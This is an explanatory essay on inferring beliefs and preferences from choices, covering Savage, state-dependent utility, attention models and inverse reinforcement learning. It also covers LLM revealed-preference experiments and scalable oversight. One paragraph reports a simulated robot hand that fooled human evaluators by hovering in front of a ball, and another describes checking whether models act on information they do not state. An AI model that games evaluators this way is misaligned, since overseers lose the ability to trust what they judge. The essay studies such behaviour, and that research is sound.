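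## Separating what the chooser wants from what the chooser believes

On a cloudy morning the principal takes an umbrella to work. The assistant, which sees only this choice, can't tell whether she thinks rain is likely or thinks it unlikely but hates getting wet.

Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 0.3, and carrying the umbrella adds 10 to her utility if it rains and takes away 2 if it stays dry. The expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so she carries it. Now suppose instead that she puts the chance at 0.6, gains 5 in the rain and loses 3.5 in the dry. The expected gain is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3.5, which is also 1.6, because rain still contributes 3 and dry weather still takes away 1.4. If we also halve the utilities of her other options in rain and multiply their utilities in dry weather by 1.75, the two descriptions predict the same choice every time.

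The difference matters once the assistant knows more about the weather than she does. Suppose a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 0.25. If her gains are 10 and −2, she should still carry the umbrella, for an expected gain of 1, but if they are 5 and −3.5, she should leave it at home, because carrying it has an expected gain of −1.375.

Watching her react to evidence doesn't show which description is right. If she sees a dark cloud, Bayes' rule multiplies her weight on each state by how likely such a cloud is in that state. These likelihoods are the same in both descriptions, so the two descriptions still predict the same choices.

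### Savage's route to a unique probability

In 1954, Leonard Savage proposed a way to derive beliefs and utilities together from choices between acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella is an act, and so is taking a bet that pays £10 if it rains.

Bets reveal which events she thinks more likely. Four tosses of a coin have 16 possible results. Suppose she would rather win £10 if it rains than if any of four chosen results comes up, but would rather win it on any of five results than on rain. If she thinks all 16 equally likely, her probability of rain lies between 4/16 and 5/16, and using more tosses narrows the range. Once every event has a probability, the assistant can treat acts as gambles with known probabilities and find her utilities as in the standard gamble.

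Savage's axioms require, among other things, that outcomes two acts share do not affect the chooser's preference between them, that her ranking of outcomes is the same in every state, and that the event she prefers to bet on does not depend on the prize. If her choices satisfy the axioms, she maximises expected utility with a single probability for each event and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

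This uniqueness requires that an outcome be worth the same in every state. Robert Aumann challenged this requirement in a 1971 letter to Savage, with the example of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss even if he thinks she has no more than an even chance of surviving, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage's method would overstate his confidence that she will live.

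The axioms don't exclude all such cases. They forbid her ranking of outcomes to change with the state, but every outcome could still matter twice as much to her in the rain. In general, let pᵢ be her probability of state i and xᵢ the outcome of an act in that state. For any other probabilities qᵢ, all positive like the pᵢ,

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) = Σ qᵢ [(pᵢ/qᵢ) u(xᵢ)].

The right-hand side is an expected utility with probabilities qᵢ and a utility function that depends on the state. In the umbrella example, doubling the probability of rain halves the utilities in the rain. Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the new pair of probabilities and utilities also satisfies Savage's axioms, because the axioms restrict only choices and the choices have not changed. The assistant can still compare utility differences within one state, but it cannot compare a difference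 in the rain with a difference in dry weather.

Even the assumption that money is worth the same in every state is ambiguous when there are two currencies, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990. Suppose a euro will be worth £1 if the government wins an election and 50p if it loses. The principal, whose utility is proportional to pounds, is indifferent between receiving £10 if the government wins and £10 if it loses. An observer who assumes that pounds have a constant value infers that she thinks the government has a one-half probability of winning. She is also indifferent between €10 if the government wins and €20 if it loses, so an observer who assumes that euros have a constant value infers a probability of two thirds.

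### Remedies and what they cost

Jacques Drèze's remedy, which he first proposed in 1961, uses events that the chooser can influence. Suppose the principal bets on whether she will finish a report by Friday. She works harder if she has bet on finishing, so her chance of finishing is 0.6 with some bets and 0.3 with others. To rescale the probabilities, we would multiply the chance of finishing by some number b and the chance of not finishing by some number c. The new probabilities must sum to 1 in both cases:

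0.6b + 0.4c = 1 and 0.3b + 0.7c = 1.

The only solution is b = c = 1, so no other probabilities fit. With more states, the same argument needs as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

This excludes rain, which she can't influence. The calculation also assumes that working harder costs her nothing and that the rescaling of utilities doesn't vary from one bet to another. Baccelli shows that, under the same assumptions, influence is unnecessary if the chooser doesn't maximise expected utility. For example, a cautious person might consider a range of probabilities and judge each act by the least favourable one. She then uses a low chance of rain for a bet on rain and a high chance for a bet against it, and this variation can identify her beliefs. An observer gets no such variation from someone who follows Savage's theory perfectly and can't influence the states.

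Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested in 1983 that the observer also ask about hypothetical probabilities. The assistant might ask the principal how high the chance of rain would have to be for her to carry an umbrella. If her utilities for carrying it are 10 in rain and −2 in dry weather, she should answer one in six, because 10 × 1/6 = 2 × 5/6. If they are 5 and −3.5, she should answer about 41%. Her answer gives the ratio of the two utilities, and with enough actual choices the assistant can then work out how likely she thinks rain is.

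But the chooser has to imagine holding a belief she doesn't hold, and no actual choice can check her answer. The 1983 method also relies on a hypothetical probability that the observer picks arbitrarily, so the resulting beliefs are not guaranteed to be unique, as Karni and Philippe Mongin show in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) describes a related method that does give a unique probability. The chooser ranks lotteries over combinations of states and prizes, such as a 30% chance of "rain and an umbrella", and these rankings must agree with her ranking of acts within each state.

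Karni and Mongin add that this method can give different probabilities from the standard one even when her choices look state-independent. They argue that when the two differ, this method's probabilities measure her beliefs better. Robert Nau went further in 2001 and recommended treating probability as a primitive concept that people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports".

### Beliefs behind investments

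Economists who study investors usually assume that money has the same utility in every state. Recovering that utility is easier if the observer also knows the probabilities of the returns. Polemarchakis and Selden (1984), in *On the Recoverability of Risk and Time Preferences*, prove that demand for current consumption, a safe asset and a risky asset reveals the utility function for future consumption up to positive affine transformation, even if the observer knows only the mean and variance of the risky return.

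Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017), in *The Identification of Beliefs From Asset Demand*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the probabilities. Their investor divides her wealth between spending now and buying assets, and maximises

u(x₀) + β Σ πₛ u(xₛ),

where x₀ is current consumption, xₛ is consumption in future state s, πₛ is her probability of that state and β is a discount factor. The observer sees her demand for every combination of prices and wealth within some range. In the 2015 working version, the proof first recovers u from the way her demand changes with current consumption, provided that u is smooth enough for its derivatives at one point to determine it everywhere. Because the same u applies in every future state, the observer can then look for the probabilities, asset payoffs and future incomes that explain her investments.

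Observed choices may not reveal an investor's beliefs even if the observer knows her utility function. Suppose she has logarithmic utility, a single risky asset and no other future income. She then invests a share β/(1 + β) of her wealth, where β is her discount factor, whether she expects the asset to double in value or to halve. If β is 0.95, that share is about 49%. To identify her beliefs, each possible state must affect her marginal utility, as her investments vary, in a way that no combination of other states can reproduce. If she can also buy a safe asset, and the risky one pays a different amount in every state, this condition holds for most utility functions, but not for the exponential one that economists often use. Kübler and Polemarchakis note in a supplement that finitely many observations can never identify her beliefs exactly, although estimates converge to them as the observations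 become dense.

A finite record can still contradict the model. *Revealed Rationality* describes Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's 2015 axiom, which holds exactly when one belief and one concave utility function for money explain all of an investor's choices. Suppose the principal can buy slips that pay £1 if it rains and others that pay £1 if it stays dry. When rain slips cost twice as much as dry slips, she buys three rain slips and one dry slip. When the prices are equal, she buys four rain slips and nine dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP, but no single belief and concave utility function explain both. With concave utility, she would buy more rain slips than dry ones at double the price only if she thought rain at least twice as likely as dry weather, and she would buy more dry slips at equal prices only if she thought rain no more likely than dry weather.

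A utility function for money that has one shape in rain and another in dry weather could explain both purchases. The record of choices can therefore be evidence against the assumption that the shape is the same in both. It can't test whether the scale is the same, because a change in the probabilities can always offset a change in scale.

### Choosers with information the observer lacks

The principal may look at the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella, but the assistant sees only whether she took it and whether it rained. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from the problem that standard choice data don't separate utilities from perceptions. The assistant can make progress on separating them, even without knowing what she saw, if it records how her choices vary with the actual weather.

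Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and she carries the umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Out of 100 days, she carries it on 24 wet days and 14 dry days, and leaves it at home on 6 wet days and 56 dry days. Let G be what she gains from having it in the rain and L what she loses by carrying it in the dry. If she uses her information well, she can't do better by leaving the umbrella at home on all the days when she now carries it, so 24G ≥ 14L. She also can't do better by carrying it on all the days when she now leaves it at home, so 6G ≤ 56L. L therefore lies between 0.11 and 1.71 times G, a range that includes the ratios of 0.2 and 0.7 in the two descriptions of her at the start of this section.

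Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, prove that the absence of such improving switches characterises someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. The condition can reveal which prize she prefers even when raw frequencies obscure it. In an example from the 2011 draft, she chooses between two places, say a left and a right counter, each with one of two prizes, say curry and soup. Curry is on the left half the time. She goes left on 90% of the days when curry is on the left, but also on 70% of the days when soup is. She therefore gets curry only 30% of the time when it is on the right, and an observer who saw only those days might think she preferred soup. But she gets curry 56% of the time when she goes left and 75% of the time when she goes right. In both cases, switching counters would give her soup more often, so she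 must prefer curry.

If curry were on the left 80% of the time, the same frequencies would fit neither preference. She would get curry on only 43% of the days she went right, so someone who liked curry would do better by always going left. She would get curry on 84% of the days she went left, so someone who liked soup would do better by going right on those days.

This approach assumes that the chooser's beliefs are accurate on average, so the observer does not need to know them. Someone who goes right because she wrongly thinks curry is usually there would look irrational or seem to like soup.

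Caplin and Mark Dean extended the method in 2015 to people who decide how much attention to pay. They add the condition that swapping a person's attention between decisions with different stakes must not raise her total expected gain. Suppose a diner picks the better dish 90% of the time when it is worth £1 more to her than the other, but only 60% of the time when it is worth £10 more. Swapping her attention between the two decisions would raise the total expected gain from £6.90 to £9.60 while using the same amount of attention overall. The difficulty of paying attention can't explain her choices, unless it differs between the two decisions for some other reason.

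Jay Lu showed in 2016 how to infer the chooser's information without observing the state. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) adapts his method, which uses choices between an uncertain act and lotteries with known chances. Each morning, the assistant offers the principal either £10 if it rains or a lottery with a 50% chance of £10. If she chooses the rain bet on 20% of mornings, then on about 20% of mornings she thinks rain more likely than not. Varying the chance in the lottery shows how often her probability of rain exceeds any given level. When choices between other pairs of acts are included, the frequencies also determine her utility function up to positive affine transformation.

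Lu's method treats all the variation in her choices as a response to information, whereas the logit rule treats it as noise. If she sometimes picks the worse option by mistake, the assistant will conclude that her beliefs vary more than they do. The inference also assumes that £10 is worth the same to her in the rain as in the dry.

### Hausman's objection

Daniel Hausman argued in 2000 that choices can't define preferences, because a choice reveals a preference only given what the chooser believes. If the principal passes up curry for a dish labelled "lasagne" that is in fact moussaka, she has not revealed that she prefers moussaka to curry, because she may not know that moussaka was on offer.

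Savage's theory derives both the chooser's beliefs and her utilities from her choices, so the observer doesn't need to know her beliefs beforehand. This requires assuming that her utility for an outcome doesn't depend on the state, which her choices can't test. The observer also has to assume that she understands which outcome each act would lead to in each state.

Johanna Thoma defended revealed preference in 2021 with a more modest claim. She accepts that economists need to know something about how people see their options, but argues that this affects only how the options are described. If we describe a diner's choice as one between "what she takes to be lasagne" and curry, we can still interpret her preference in terms of behaviour. This is a reasonable reply for an economist who wants to predict the diner's choices at the same canteen. But an assistant that orders for her and knows the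 dish is moussaka can't work out from that preference whether to order it.

### Asking for the beliefs separately

It is easy to ask a language model for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Asking for both is useful because, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds, choices under uncertainty can pin down the expected utilities that best explain a model's behaviour while revealing little about the beliefs and utilities they combine.

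In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then used a logit rule to estimate which costs for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities. Only the ratios of these costs are meaningful. For example, if a false negative costs four times as much as a false positive and deferral is not possible, the model should diagnose the condition whenever it puts the probability above 20%.

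The researchers also asked the models what costs they were using. The table shows how often each model's decision was best given the stated probabilities and either the estimated costs or the costs the model reported. For the last column, the researchers included the true probability in the question, used it in place of the stated one, and re-estimated the costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs estimated from decisions | Estimated costs, true probability given |
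|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The estimated costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. A high score can also mean little when a model almost always defers, as some did in some of the tasks, because a deferral cost near zero explains that behaviour whatever the model believes about the patient.

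Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The implied cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal. If beliefs and costs are separate, we can predict the benefit of these instructions by changing the costs and keeping the beliefs fixed. The correlation between predicted and actual benefits was 0.56, and rose to 0.91 when the prediction used the costs the models had actually adopted.

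Yamin and colleagues also told the models the true probabilities. Predictions that changed the beliefs but kept the costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits. The correlation was 0.75 when the researchers re-estimated the costs too. Supplying a probability had also changed the implied costs, and the models behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. Costs estimated in one setting therefore may not stay the same when a model gets better information.

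The estimates also depend on whether the models act on the probabilities they state. Adding random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. A systematic error would matter more. If a model acts on odds twice as high as those it states, the estimated cost of a false negative relative to a false positive will be twice its true value, as in the umbrella example.

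*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a partial check. If a model's decisions depend on the case only through the probability it states, then once we know that probability, learning whether the patient was ill should not help us predict the decision. The check can expose a model that acts on information missing from its stated probability. But a model that always acts on twice the stated odds would pass, because the stated probability still determines the probability it acts on.

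Developers face the reverse problem when people judge an AI system's behaviour. In an early experiment, human evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a successful grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. The system would then learn that grasping the ball is good, instead of learning to hold its hand in front of the ball.

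In their model, an evaluator assigns a value to certain features of behaviour. The feedback is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. If the developer knows these beliefs, each piece of feedback gives a linear equation for the unknown values. Suppose the evaluator gives 5 points to every video in which the hand seems to grasp the ball gently and none to the others, but never sees what looks like a rough grasp. The feedback then shows only that grasping and gentleness are worth 5 points together. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot can neither grasp roughly nor be gentle without grasping. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour if each combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about the videos.

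A developer won't know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, or even the full list of features the evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré therefore also consider a broader model that can represent every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's true beliefs allow. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. Adding features makes the model more likely to cover the evaluator's real beliefs, but it also adds unknown values, so the developer may need feedback on more varied behaviour to determine them.

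## Options the chooser overlooked and errors of unknown form

The principal chooses soup from a menu that also lists curry. The assistant would normally conclude that she finds the soup at least as good, but she may not have read as far as the curry. Economists call the options that a chooser compares her consideration set. If the assistant assumes that any part of the menu could be her consideration set, every record of choices fits every ranking, because she may have noticed only the dish she chose each time. Choice frequencies don't reveal her ranking either. As *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out, if she chooses curry on 73% of days and lasagne on the rest, she may have noticed only curry on the curry days and only lasagne on the others.

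### What a changed choice reveals

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option the chooser has not noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. This is true of someone who has no idea the option was there, and of someone who looks only at the first page of search results. It may be false if an unnoticed dish clutters a menu board and hides another dish.

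Suppose a chooser takes x from a menu but takes something else when y is removed. If she had overlooked y, she would have compared the same options both times and taken x again. So she noticed y, and because she took x anyway, she prefers x to y.

| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Curry, lasagne, soup | Curry |
| Curry, lasagne | Curry |
| Lasagne, soup | Lasagne |
| Curry, soup | Soup |

The choices from pairs form a cycle, so no strict ranking fits them if she notices everything. Under the weaker assumption, she must prefer curry to lasagne, because removing lasagne from the full menu changes her choice from curry to soup. Removing soup doesn't change her choice, so soup could rank anywhere, and three of the six strict rankings remain. If soup is her favourite, she overlooks it whenever lasagne is available. If soup is her least favourite, she overlooks only curry, and only when the menu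 is curry and soup.

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that if an observer has seen a choice from every menu, the choices reveal only these comparisons and those that follow from them by transitivity. They also prove that the choices fit the model if and only if the comparisons contain no cycle.

In one example, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. From x, y, z and t she takes z. When y sells out, the shop moves x into the aisle and she takes x. When z sells out too, the shop moves t in and she takes t. She therefore prefers z to y and x to z, and by transitivity x to y. Yet she never takes x when y is in stock, because both come in large boxes and the shop never puts them in the same aisle. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging y better than x if someone sometimes takes y when x is available but never takes x when y is. For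 this shopper, their criterion wrongly ranks y above x.

If the principal's choices are perfectly consistent, the assistant learns nothing about her ranking from this method, because removing a dish she didn't take never changes her choice. She may be choosing the best dish each time or noticing only the dish she takes. If she always noticed at least two dishes, her choices from pairs would reveal the whole ranking, but nobody who did so could make the choices in the table. Masatlioglu and colleagues also suggest using eye-tracking or other evidence of what a person looked at.

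### Options noticed at random

In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) assume instead that the chooser notices each option with its own fixed probability and takes the best one she has noticed. Suppose the principal prefers curry to lasagne, but notices curry on 40% of days and lasagne, independently, on 90%. She then takes curry on 40% of days, lasagne on 0.6 × 90% = 54%, and nothing on the remaining 6%. An observer who used the logit rule would think she preferred lasagne.

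Removing dishes reveals her actual ranking, because she takes a dish more often only when a dish she prefers to it is removed. Removing curry raises the share of days she takes lasagne from 54% to 90%, but removing lasagne leaves curry at 40%, so she prefers curry. The same test would show how she ranks soup against curry.

The days when she takes nothing also reveal how often she notices each dish. Let q(a, b) be the probability that she takes nothing when the menu is {a, b}. The probability that she overlooks a is then

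√[q(a, b) q(a, c) / q(b, c)].

If she notices soup half the time, she takes nothing on 6% of days from curry and lasagne, 30% from curry and soup, and 5% from lasagne and soup. The formula gives √(0.06 × 0.3 / 0.05) = 0.6, so she overlooks curry on 60% of days. Choice frequencies therefore identify both her ranking and her attention. They don't measure how much better she likes curry, since in this model they depend only on her attention and her ranking of the dishes.

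These results require the probability of noticing a dish to be the same on every menu. The 2012 working version proves that every ranking fits the choices again if this probability can vary freely from menu to menu. For example, lasagne can rank first if she notices lasagne on 54% of days and curry on 87% when both are available, but lasagne on 90% and curry on 40% when each is the only dish available. Manzini and Mariotti cite evidence that the random influences on whether households consider different brands are roughly uncorrelated. This supports independence between brands, but doesn't show that attention to one brand stays the same when others are removed.

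The method also relies on her sometimes taking nothing. If she always eats, and rereads the board until she notices something, then how often she picks each dish when only curry and lasagne are offered is consistent with her preferring either one.

Experiments suggest that attention changes easily. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, set the value of each attribute of the options, so he knew what participants should prefer. They reacted far more to some attributes than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. An economist who estimates tastes from such reactions could mistake a change in attention for a strong preference.

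Market data may not separate preferences from consideration either. In 2021, Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl proposed comparing how one product's price affects demand for a second product with how the second's price affects demand for the first. The two effects should be equal if buyers consider every product. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) argues that they can differ even for fully attentive buyers, if those buyers' choices depend on how much income they have left. The paper therefore aims to estimate welfare gains and losses without identifying either preferences or consideration.

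### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Overlooking options is only one kind of error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer can infer without knowing how a person errs. They describe the person by a reward function R, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer already knows the person's policy π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

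Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the chooser's policy π, because the planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward. More observations can't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. Let R_π be 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for all others. The following pairs of planner and reward function all produce exactly her behaviour.

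| Planner | Reward function | What maximising this reward would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | R_π | Copying everything she does, including her mistakes |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −R_π | Doing anything except what she would do |
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Every action is equally good |

More plausible pairs have the same problem. If she likes curry but often forgets to look for it, she would behave exactly like someone with the opposite tastes whose planner reverses them and then makes the same mistakes.

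The assistant can't avoid this problem by being cautious. Suppose curry is worth 1 to her and soup −1, or the other way round, and lasagne is worth 0. Ordering lasagne loses 1 in either case, while ordering curry or soup risks losing 2. In general, any policy's losses under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so one of the two losses must be at least half that gap. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

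### Does the simplest explanation win?

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs any fitting pair can produce π in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn π into any of the pairs in the table, so each of those pairs is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines, so a plausible pair and its reverse have nearly the same complexity. These results assume a programming language in which such steps are short, but someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single symbol.

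Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the right pair is more complex than the ones in the table. The right pair has to include the exact strength of every bias and details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so specifying the pair requires settling questions that behaviour leaves open. And nobody has found a simple way to derive the pair from behaviour, despite a long search.

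These arguments are not conclusive. The principal's behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program for it might store her goals and biases and work out her actions from them. The pairs in the table would then be slightly longer than the right one, because they would have to include that program. Even a slight difference could matter, because if each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

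But this doesn't help much with the reversed pair. Which of the two is shorter may depend on whether the language makes it easier to find a maximum or a minimum. A brain also may not have separate parts for storing goals and pursuing them, so it might be unclear which part of even the shortest program to call the reward.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude a planner that ignores the reward, since it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes the pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses one pair in some situations and another pair in the rest.

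### Restricting the errors

The observer can assume a particular kind of error, as Masatlioglu and colleagues do. But Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to wrong reward functions. In 2023, Joey Hong and colleagues showed that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is still well defined when the model is wrong, so a definite answer is not evidence that the model is right.

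*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the effect of such errors by assuming that the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function close to the true one. This assumption covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, or whose choices are somewhat more random than the observer thinks. It excludes the cases that Hong and colleagues warn about, where a tiny change in behaviour corresponds to a large change in reward.

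A specific model of errors can at least be tested against behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention. In one simple scenario, an observer who assumed full attention could not reproduce the driver's behaviour, even by adjusting the assumed rewards, randomness of choice and discount rate together.

Knowing the right kind of error may still not be enough to recover the chooser's utility function. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies people whose plans change over time because of how they discount the future. Even if the observer knows exactly how they discount, two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in them but have different optimal plans for someone who discounts consistently.

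### Learning from tasks with a known goal

The assistant could study the principal's mistakes by asking her to order for colleagues whose tastes it already knows. If she is trying to please them and usually orders dishes they like, the assistant can reject a planner that minimises reward.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network on behaviour in tasks with known rewards, then use it to infer the rewards in new tasks. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the method can infer rewards as well as the behaviour allows without a model of the errors. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards got 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared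 with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards, while standard imitation methods made no progress.

The method needed a lot of data. On another set of flawed demonstrations of the same task, it scored 78% with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. The proof also requires people to err the same way in the new tasks as in the training tasks. The principal may read the board more carefully when ordering for colleagues, so her orders for them may not show how she errs when ordering for herself.

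### Evidence about how she decides

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a game of poker. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. These goals are opposites. We could tell which goal she has if we could see whether her decision depends on the cards or on Bob's manner. But with a human brain, we would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards. In a comment on a forum post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that Armstrong would consider even a perfect model of the brain insufficient without a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

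The principal can also tell the assistant that she meant to order curry. To use this, the assistant has to assume that her statements are more reliable than her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observations alone can't supply "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's mistakes.

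The problem is especially serious for ambitious value learning, which the forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* defines as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that an AI system could maximise to achieve better results for people than they could themselves. Copying people would at best match their performance, so the system has to distinguish their goals from their mistakes. The essay assumes unlimited computing power and data, including data on what a person would do in simulated worlds with false memories.

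Commenters on the essay questioned whether such data would reveal one person's values, since different memories might produce a person with different values. One suggested first learning how people want their lives to go, then learning their utility function only from lives that go that way. The essay's author replied that this still assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go. For example, they might ask not to be manipulated, but be better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

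They also disagreed about whether a true utility function exists. The author argued that we could rank all possible sequences of actions and choose a utility function that makes the best one optimal. Another commenter objected that "best" already assumes a standard that nobody can state precisely.

### Acting on several candidates

The assistant may not need to identify a single utility function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the action with the best worst-case result. This helps little if every planner is possible, because every reward function then fits the evidence.

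Masatlioglu and colleagues' assumption leaves three rankings for the choices of curry, lasagne and soup. All three put curry above lasagne, so the assistant can safely order curry when the menu has only curry and lasagne, but they disagree about curry and soup. Suppose the assistant picks one utility function for each ranking, giving 0 to the worst dish and 1 to the best, and orders the dish with the higher worst-case utility. Soup is worst in one ranking and curry is never worst, so the assistant would order curry, whichever functions it picked, from the same menu from which the principal took soup. This is hard to justify unless she is likely to have overlooked one of only two dishes, and the worst-case rule does not depend on how likely that is.

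## Learning rewards from sequences of actions

Some choices also determine which options the chooser will have next. A driver who turns left reaches different junctions from one who turns right, so she may take an unpleasant road because it leads to a good one. An observer who treated each turn as a separate choice from a menu would conclude that she likes the unpleasant road.

Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the chooser is in a state s, such as a junction, and takes an action a, such as a turn. She receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. The probabilities of moving to each new state, called the dynamics, depend only on s and a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. Her policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. In the simplest model,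 she follows the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an observed policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a known reward function. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes it as similar in spirit to revealed-preference theory. In revealed-preference terms, the options are whole courses of action, the dynamics determine which courses are available, and the utility is the discounted total reward. The observer also wants to divide this total into rewards for single steps, to predict behaviour in environments where the same steps lead to different states. But choices in one environment often do not determine this division uniquely.

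### Bus engines and robots

In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal control of a system reveals the costs the controller is minimising. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, called dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust estimated the costs behind the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for a bus fleet and chose when to replace each engine. Replacing an engine early wastes money, but waiting risks a breakdown, so each decision depended on what Zurcher expected to happen later.

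Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 2000, to give robots and other agents a reward function for tasks where nobody could write one down. In their basic case, the observed policy is optimal and the reward depends only on the state. The observed action in every state must then lead to at least as high an expected total reward as any other action, and these conditions are linear inequalities in the reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, just as total indifference rationalises any record of choices. Ng and Russell therefore used linear programming to pick a reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but the observed behaviour is no evidence that the margin should be large.

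Both fields later adopted a softmax model of behaviour, which applies the logit rule to the long-run value of each action. Economists derive it from reward shocks that only the chooser sees, while machine-learning researchers derive it from a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models produce the same policy in suitable units, so they cannot be distinguished using records of states and actions.

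### What softmax behaviour determines

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) the value of being in s. In the softmax model,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, b), where the sum is over all actions b, and

π(a|s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes a in s, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the state she reaches. Taking logarithms of the last equation and substituting for Q gives

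r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer can estimate π and the dynamics from a long enough record, and we can assume that γ is known, but the values V are unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any V, this formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent, which leaves one unknown for each state.

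If two reward functions r and r̃ produce the same policy, we can subtract one formula from the other. Writing Φ for the difference between their values, we get

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

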